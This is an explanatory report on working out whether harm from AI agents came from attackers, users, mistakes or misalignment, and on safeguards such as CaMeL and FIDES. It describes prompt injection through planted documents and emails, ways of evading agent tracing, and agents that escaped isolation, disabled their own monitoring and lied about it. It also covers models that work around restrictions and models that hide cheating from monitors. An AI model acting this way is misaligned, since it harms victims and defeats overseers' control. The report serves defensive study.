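In the three failures, the model kept including patients' identification numbers even after the planted document that may have started the problem was removed. Ahad and colleagues think this behavior came from medical terms in the reports that the agents had saved to the shared store.

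Several features of the test make the success rate look better than it might be in practice:

- Ahad and colleagues ran the experiment six times, changing the set-up between runs, and report the last run as the definitive one. It was the first to meet all their targets. Two of the earlier runs each had a false alarm.
- With only 14 harmless cases, a method that raised a false alarm almost one time in five could still have got through without any by luck.
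- They prepared the documents specially for the study, and the agents ran on small open models in one main type of system.
- Each case had a single planted document. If an attacker plants two and either is enough to cause the harm, removing one at a time will never stop it. In a store of 91 documents, about the size used here, an investigator who had to try every pair would face 4,095 combinations.

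The method also can't show what anyone intended. A manager who misunderstood the privacy rules might, in good faith, write a policy that tells agents to include customer numbers. Removing that policy would stop the harm, just as removing an attacker's document would. The experiment distinguishes a bad document from a bad model, but the investigator still has to find out who wrote the document and why to know whether it was an attack or a mistake.

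OpenAI did something similar when it restored its usual safeguards and repeated the security test. Hugging Face had neither the models nor the test, so it could not have done this. The organisation whose system is under suspicion is often the one best able to run such an experiment.

### Tracing an agent to an account

Hugging Face learned who owned the agents only because OpenAI happened to find the stolen credentials and report them. *Who Owns This Agent?* uses the case to argue that victims need a quicker way to trace an agent. Most capable agents send their text to a model on an AI company's computers, and the company normally records which customer's account each request came from. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find the right record:

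1. The victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a distinctive marker, such as an unusual reference number, in something the agent will read.
3. It tells AI companies what the marker is and roughly when the agent read it.
4. Each company searches its logs for that period and looks up the account behind any match.

In the researchers' tests, a simple search found every reference number that reached the model. Searching works less well against a malicious user, who can use software to reword everything before the model sees it. For such cases, the researchers use markers that should survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or a web page's purpose. Any one of these markers also appears in many innocent conversations, so the company looks for a secret combination of them.

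When the researchers put five features in a conversation and required at least three to match, they found 96.4% of the marked conversations, but 1.5% of unmarked ones also matched. If 10,000 other conversations were taking place at the time, about 150 innocent ones would match. With nine features and at least six matches, only about 20 innocent conversations would match, but the search would miss about a fifth of the marked ones. Someone would need to check the matches, because it would be unfair to accuse a customer based on a match alone.

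A malicious user who knows which features the searchers might choose can evade the search more effectively. When the researchers had software rewrite all of those features, the five-feature search found only 19.2% of the marked conversations, down from 96.4%. Web pages were harder to disguise, and the share found there fell only from 96.9% to 93.9%. The rewriting can also remove information the agent needs. In a test with nine features, it removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages.

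The method doesn't cover agents that run entirely on their owner's computers. It also relies on the AI company to search its logs honestly, which is harder to count on when the agents may be its own. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both held the logs and owned the agents. A search could have helped only if it had included OpenAI's internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

### Why an account does not settle intent

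The researchers designed their method to work whether the owner is malicious, careless or the victim of a prompt injection, so an account name can't show which of these applies. If the police had traced the email that leaked the merger file back to Maria's assistant, they would have found Maria's account in all four versions of the story. Somebody might also have stolen the account.

The company's logs can still be useful after the trace because they contain the owner's instructions to the agent. But these instructions can make owners look more innocent or more guilty than they are. The spies who used Claude in 2025 claimed to be testing their clients' security, so parts of their logs would have looked innocent. OpenAI's staff had told their agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, which looks malicious out of context.

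To judge intent, an investigator must compare the instructions with other evidence, such as whether the supposed clients exist and what happened to the stolen data. In OpenAI's case, the test was a known one, and its tasks did not include Hugging Face. The company also told the victim on the day it realized the connection. A detective would ask similar questions in a case without AI, such as a robbery in which an employee used a company car.

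Whether the cause was an attack or misalignment matters less for some purposes. A victim seeking compensation under the EU's product liability rules, for example, may not need to know whether an attacker was involved. But someone deciding whether to arrest a person, repair a document store or retrain a model needs to know which of them caused the harm.

### Whether the system knew

If an investigator can rule out a malicious person, they still have to decide whether the system made a mistake or was misaligned, which depends on what it knew. This was fairly easy to determine for the Hugging Face agents because they wrote down what they knew. It was less clear in the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in October 2026.

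Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

Working around a restriction suggests that the system noticed it, which points towards misalignment, but the system may have misunderstood it. Suppose a company tells an agent to practise filling in forms on a copy of a website. The copy fails to load, and the agent finds and uses the real site instead. The site's owner receives the same form whether this was a mistake or misalignment. It was a mistake if nothing in the agent's instructions or on the page showed that the site was real, and misalignment if the agent's reasoning shows that it recognised the real site and went ahead anyway.

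*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of excessive persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

If the agent sincerely misread its instructions, it made a mistake, but its false denial makes a sincere misreading harder to believe, because a person who lies about an action usually knows it was wrong. That inference is weaker for an AI system, because models also give false accounts of their work without any sign of a motive, as Claude did when it told the spies about login details that did not work. An investigator would want to know whether the agent still had a record of its action when it denied it, and what it wrote in its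 reasoning beforehand.

A model's written reasoning may be incomplete, so researchers could also examine its internal activity for signs that it recognised the limits of what it was allowed to do. For most leading models, only the developer has the access needed to do this.

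## Which safeguards work against which problem

A company often has to respond to a break-in before it knows the cause, as Hugging Face did. Ideally, safeguards would work against every cause, but most act at only one point. Some act on the user, others on the AI system's aims or its errors, and others limit what the system can do.

The table shows how ten kinds of safeguard affect the four causes in the merger-file example. "Direct" means the safeguard acts on that cause, though it may still fail. "Partial" means it helps in some cases, and "mixed" means it can help or make things worse.

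| Safeguard | Malicious user | Outside attacker | Mistake | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Direct | Little | Little | Little |
| Refusal training | Direct | Partial | Little | Little |
| Account monitoring | Direct | Partial | Little | Partial |
| Oversight during training | Little | Partial | Little | Direct |
| Interpretability | Partial | Partial | Little | Direct |
| More capable models | Mixed | Mixed | Direct | Mixed |
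| Output checks | Partial | Partial | Direct | Partial |
| Staged deployment | Partial | Partial | Direct | Partial |
| Information-flow control | Little | Direct | Partial | Partial |
| Limited permissions, isolation and halting | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm | Limits harm |

### Acting on the user

Shah and colleagues suggest allowing only vetted groups to use models with dangerous capabilities, and restricting users who often set off safety alarms. Vetting would not have stopped the stranger who emailed Maria, because Maria would have passed and the stranger exploited her assistant. It might not have stopped Maria's own theft either, if her employer vetted her before she decided to leave.

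Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests that look harmful. It can stop a user who plainly asks for something harmful, and sometimes an outside attacker whose hidden text tells an agent to delete every file. But a polite request to forward some papers gives the model no obvious reason to refuse. Refusals also do little about mistakes and misalignment, because in those cases usually nobody has asked for anything harmful.

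Account monitoring can reveal a pattern across requests that look innocent individually. Shah and colleagues mention software that scores text for likely harm, detectors that read the model's internal activity, and people who check the output. The spies who used Claude in 2025 got past its refusals by splitting their attack into small tasks, but Anthropic still found their accounts. Monitoring might also pick up strange activity by a hijacked or misaligned agent. It seldom reveals a model's mistakes, because the affected user's account looks like any other honest user's.

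Developers would prefer to remove a dangerous ability from the model altogether, which researchers call unlearning. Shah and colleagues say that nobody has yet done this reliably and that it may damage too many legitimate uses.

### Acting on the system's aims

In the misalignment version of the leak, the assistant sent the file because its developer had rewarded it for closing requests. With better oversight during training, the reward would also have depended on what the assistant sent. For work that people find hard to judge, Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people find faults in an answer. They expect supervision to become harder as a system's abilities exceed those of its overseers, which is one way more capable models can make misalignment worse.

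Oversight can cover only some of the situations a system will meet, so safety depends largely on whether good behaviour carries over to the rest. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Anthropic in 2026, Kutasov and colleagues studied this by training older Claude models in several ways and testing them on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on their dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

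Training on cases that resembled the test was less useful. It improved the test score, but separate audits showed no improvement. A developer who looked only at the score would have thought this method worked too.

Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in December. In its *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some methods did not generalize, so the two accounts are compatible. Developers therefore have to test behaviour in situations unlike those used in training.

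Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could reveal a harmful goal that doesn't show in the model's answers. Researchers have also used a model's internal activity to detect when a planted instruction has diverted it from its task. Interpretability helps much less with mistakes, which, as Google DeepMind uses the term, happen because the system lacks information.

### Acting on errors

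A more capable assistant might notice that there are two Daniels and ask which one Maria meant, but it would also be more useful to a thief. The effect of greater capability on outside attacks is less clear. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) found that within two families of fairly small models, the larger ones followed planted instructions more often when they had no special defence, perhaps because they were better at carrying out instructions of any kind. But some recent models resist older attacks completely.

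Shah and colleagues also recommend "shields", which check whether an action is safe before the system takes it. A check for confidential files going to outside addresses could catch all four versions of the merger leak, because it depends on the action and not the reason for it. It is most dependable against mistakes, since nobody is trying to avoid it. Maria could get around the check by copying the text into an ordinary message, and a stranger or misaligned assistant might do the same.

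Staged deployment lets developers correct mistakes while their consequences are still small. A trial without incidents is weaker evidence that criminals, outside attackers or deceptive systems won't cause harm later, because they may wait until the stakes are higher.

### Limiting what any failure can do

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives a useful rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do because of a mistake or a planted instruction. It can also do those things because it is misaligned or because its user is malicious. If Maria's assistant cannot open the merger file, it cannot leak the file for any of these reasons.

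Limited permissions, isolation and the ability to halt a system all use this principle. Shah and colleagues apply it to misalignment by restricting and monitoring an AI system as if it were an untrusted employee.

These measures have limits. Maria's assistant must be able to open some confidential files to be useful for her work. Isolation fails if agents find a way out, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in. A halt button works only if somebody notices the problem and presses it.

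Isolation can also be too crude. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system is allowed to send email, a planted instruction can still leak secrets in a plausible message. The company then needs a safeguard that can tell a legitimate email from a malicious one when the same assistant sends both.

### How information-flow control works

Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions or use filters to find them, but attackers can keep looking for wording that works. Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that catching 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study whose attacks got past one combination of such defences every time, and past 12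 others with similar ease.

Information-flow control does not rely on the model recognising an attack. Ordinary software tracks where the agent's information came from and decides what the agent may do with it. Microsoft describes three steps:

1. The software labels each piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.
2. The labels follow the data. If the agent writes a summary of two documents, the summary is untrusted if either document was, and only people who may read both documents may read the summary.
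3. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a policy. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person.

The rule for readers is the intersection of two sets. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to answer his email. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about the figures, which he isn't allowed to see yet. Once the agent has read both emails, the possible readers of its reply are:

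*{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}*

Marco is not in the result, so the software stops the agent from sending him the reply without Alex's approval. This example has no attacker, which shows that the method can also prevent some mistakes.

Suppose Maria's assistant reads the stranger's email. The software then marks the assistant's whole context as untrusted, and the policy forbids sending files from an untrusted context. The assistant therefore can't send the merger file, even if the stranger's instruction completely fools the model.

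A simple version of this rule would make the assistant almost useless, because after reading one outside email it could no longer send a file, even if Maria had asked it to. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, reduce this problem by hiding untrusted text from the model that plans the work.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL uses two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, and Willison describe how they work together. Suppose a user asks for Bob's address to be found in the latest email so that the assistant can send him a reminder:

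1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request and writes a short program with all the steps.
2. Separate software runs the program and fetches the email, which the privileged model never sees.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts Bob's address.
4. The software records that the address came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the software checks its policy. It may allow known addresses and ask the user about any other.

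Text hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the email. But the text could cause that model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 design, which also used two models, had this weakness. CaMeL addresses it by tracking the source of every value and checking it before use.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that lets its planning model work one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and gives the planner only a name for it, such as "email 1". The planner can pass "email 1" to another tool without reading the text. If the planner has to read it, FIDES treats everything the planner does afterwards as untrusted, and the policy may block sensitive actions.

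FIDES also offers a compromise for tasks in which the next step depends on untrusted text. The planner can ask a quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker may be able to control the answer, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction, so the company can decide that the answer is safe enough to act on.

Neither system stops all manipulation. An attacker could still use an email to make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary. The attacker would not be able to send files, but Maria might make a bad decision based on the summary.

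### Tests on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace messaging (Slack) systems. Researchers plant instructions in the material that agents read, then count how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agents complete.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o. After they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. When they turned off the policy checks but still hid untrusted text, 21 attacks succeeded because the planner could still read the text and act on it.

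The protection reduced the number of tasks the agents could finish. The table shows the share they completed when there was no attack.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

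When Costa and colleagues only added checks to an ordinary agent, average completion across the four task types fell from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised the average to 50%. It did not raise completion on travel tasks, because the policy allowed many travel actions even after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o had trouble working with stored names. With o1, which reasons better, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

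Even with a better model, FIDES would still block some legitimate tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES is designed to block payments when outside text determines where the money goes, whether the file contains a genuine instruction to pay a bill or a fraudster's instruction. About 44% of the banking tasks depended on outside information in this way, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

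### Newer results and a cheaper design

Later tests of CaMeL found similarly strong protection but low task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The rival system SecureClaw completed 59 tasks but let a small share of the attacks succeed.

Xu and colleagues ran CaMeL on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. Across 13,935 attacks, 16.7% succeeded against undefended agents and 0.14% against CaMeL. Agents completed 59.4% of ordinary tasks without CaMeL but only 24.9% with it, partly because some models could not write programs that ran. One model failed to do so in 68% of cases. CaMeL also processed more than three times as much text as an undefended agent, which makes it more expensive to run.

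The same study tested defences in which the agent's own model writes the security rules. One such system, Progent, let 676 attacks through, and larger models did not write safer rules. A faulty rule can give an attacker permission to act, whereas a faulty CaMeL program usually fails to run.

Xu and colleagues therefore built CapLite, which has fixed rules for every model. The planner must choose all actions that change anything before it reads outside material. Ordinary software then checks that the user's request states each recipient, amount or destination. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite processed less text than the undefended agent. It completed 28.1% of ordinary tasks, still less than half the undefended rate. One reason is that CapLite stops and asks the user when a request doesn't name the recipient, as in "pay whoever sent the invoice". The test counted these questions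 as failures, although a real user could have answered them.

AgentDojo's attacks may now be too weak to test defences. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tried some of the original cases on a recent model, and none of the attacks worked even without a defence. In newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% succeeded against CaMeL, but with CaMeL the model completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks through, but with it the model completed 90% of the tasks. A company might reasonably prefer the filter for work where a leak would do little damage. For bank payments, it would also have to consider that an attacker who studied the filter could succeed more often.

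### Fewer interruptions for the user

Kolluri and colleagues object to the usual way of measuring how much a defense reduces an agent's usefulness. Many real agents ask a person before they send a message or change a file, but tests let the undefended agent do both without asking. They argue that it is fairer to compare the defended agent with one that keeps asking for permission. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without thinking.

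In a test on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the tasks it completed. FIDES completed a similar share of tasks but needed an average of 18.8 approvals, because it asked only when an action broke the policy. The ordinary agent finished 24.3% of all tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

The paper's own system, Prudentia, raised this to 59.1% by telling the planner about the policy in advance. It can also ask the user to approve a source instead of each action. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. The user must be right to trust the email, though, because approving it also lets through any instructions hidden in it.

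The study assumed that people would approve the actions needed for honest tasks and stop the harmful ones. It did not test how often tired users get this wrong. Fewer approval requests should help them pay attention, but the benefit could be smaller in practice than in the study.

### Where the labels get lost

Information-flow control depends on the labels staying with the data. In the original version of FIDES, a document's label could disappear when an agent saved the document and read it again in a later session. When Ahad and colleagues planted false policies in a shared document store, the label disappeared in 101 of 110 tests, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

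Their repair saves the integrity label with the document, so the next session receives both. It blocked 107 of the 110 attacks and needed only two code changes. However, it still depends on the first label being right. If a company marks everything its employees upload as trusted, a dishonest employee's document will keep that label in every later session.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's bank account number on Monday. On Tuesday, the user tells the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before. SPA keeps the account number and its label together, and shows the planner only a description of the saved item. In tests that spread tasks over several requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, but the label checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3%.

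Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of three agents, each protected with CaMeL. The user asked the group to send Julie a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicants' records, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a third. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

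Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In their wider tests, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and none with separate channels. Protecting each agent separately stopped nearly all the attacks in the test set, but an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

Some agents are harder to fit into this design. Coding agents often write free-form commands instead of choosing from a fixed list of tools. In *INFUSE* (2026), a control modelled on CaMeL barely changed how often attacks on these agents succeeded, though this was the researchers' own adaptation and another version might do better. Agents that operate a computer through its screen have to look at untrusted pages to know where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes fake cookie notices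 that a checking system could not reliably tell from real ones without also disrupting legitimate work.

These methods are only beginning to reach ordinary products. Microsoft (2026) added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, also has experimental support that does not yet cover all the agent's tools.

### What information-flow control leaves to other safeguards

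CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user is trustworthy. If Maria asks her assistant to send the merger file to her private address, the instruction comes from a trusted source. One of Microsoft's example policies would allow this theft, because it permits any message that an agent sends from a trusted context, even if the recipient could not previously read the contents.

The same policy would let the assistant send the file to the wrong Daniel after a misunderstanding. A stricter policy would also require every recipient to have permission to read the file. That would stop both leaks, but it would block Maria whenever she had a good reason to share a file with somebody new.

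Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT system is designed to catch mistakes by examining the whole program before it runs. CaMeL checks actions one at a time, so a long plan may fail only at the last step. CaMeL can also miss mistakes where the agent leaves out a necessary action. With CaMeLoT, a security team could require an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer, and to resolve or hand off every open incident before it finishes. If any path through the program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the program back for repair.

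Misalignment is harder to guard against because CaMeL and FIDES also trust the model that makes the plan. A misaligned planner could choose a harmful action before reading anything untrusted, and the integrity check would not block it. A rule about who may read the merger file would still apply, since ordinary software enforces it and the planner can't override it. Information-flow control can therefore limit the damage from misalignment, but it can't show whether the system's aims are good.

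### Whether misuse defences belong inside the model

Information-flow control places the final decision outside the model. Researchers disagree about whether defences against malicious users should do the same. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that they mostly should, because the information available to a model often doesn't show what a request is for.

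In phishing, a criminal sends a message that tricks people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message can be an ordinary note about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the link, which the model may never see. To avoid writing such messages, a model would have to refuse to write many normal emails. Email scanners and web browsers are better placed to stop the attack because they can examine the link.

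Developers such as Google DeepMind train models to refuse harmful requests and then add protection outside the model. Shah and colleagues want several layers, so that a criminal who gets past one still faces the others. Their plan includes monitoring accounts, restricting access, and protecting society at large, for example by using AI to repair weaknesses in critical software before criminals exploit them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much to rely on the model's own judgement.

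Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing when the purpose of a request depends on facts the model cannot check, a weakness the spies exploited when they told Claude they were testing their clients' security. It is less convincing when a request would be dangerous from almost anyone, such as a request for detailed instructions on making a deadly virus more infectious. Refusing such requests inconveniences few honest people, and defences outside the model may come too late once somebody has the instructions.

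Which safeguards work also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs its own model can monitor accounts and block users. If it publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests and run it where the company can't see. Defences at the target, such as email scanners and software updates, still work because they don't depend on which model the criminal used.

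### When safeguards get in each other's way

A safeguard against one problem can make another worse. Training a system to follow its user more faithfully reduces one kind of misalignment, but may also help a malicious user. Such conflicts also arise when people test a system or investigate an attack.

To find out whether a model could help with a serious crime, developers have to test what it can do when it doesn't refuse. Shah and colleagues also recommend giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them, because real criminals may put in more effort than testers do. But a model with weaker refusals is more dangerous if the test environment fails to contain it, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Tests with reduced refusals therefore need stronger isolation and closer monitoring.

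Refusals can also obstruct people responding to an attack. The safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the break-in, so the company used GLM-5.2, which it could run itself. It described privacy as a second benefit, since the attack records and the login credentials in them never left the company.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need one. It also says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. AI companies could offer vetted security teams a version that refuses fewer requests, which would combine two of the safeguards against malicious users. They would have to vet the teams before an emergency and rely on more than a user's own account of the work.

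Monitoring can conflict with training in a similar way. If a monitor catches a model cheating, the developer may want to penalise the model so that it stops. Shah and colleagues warn that the model may instead learn to hide the cheating from the monitor. They suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor's results out of training, even though training then loses a source of information about what the model is doing wrong.
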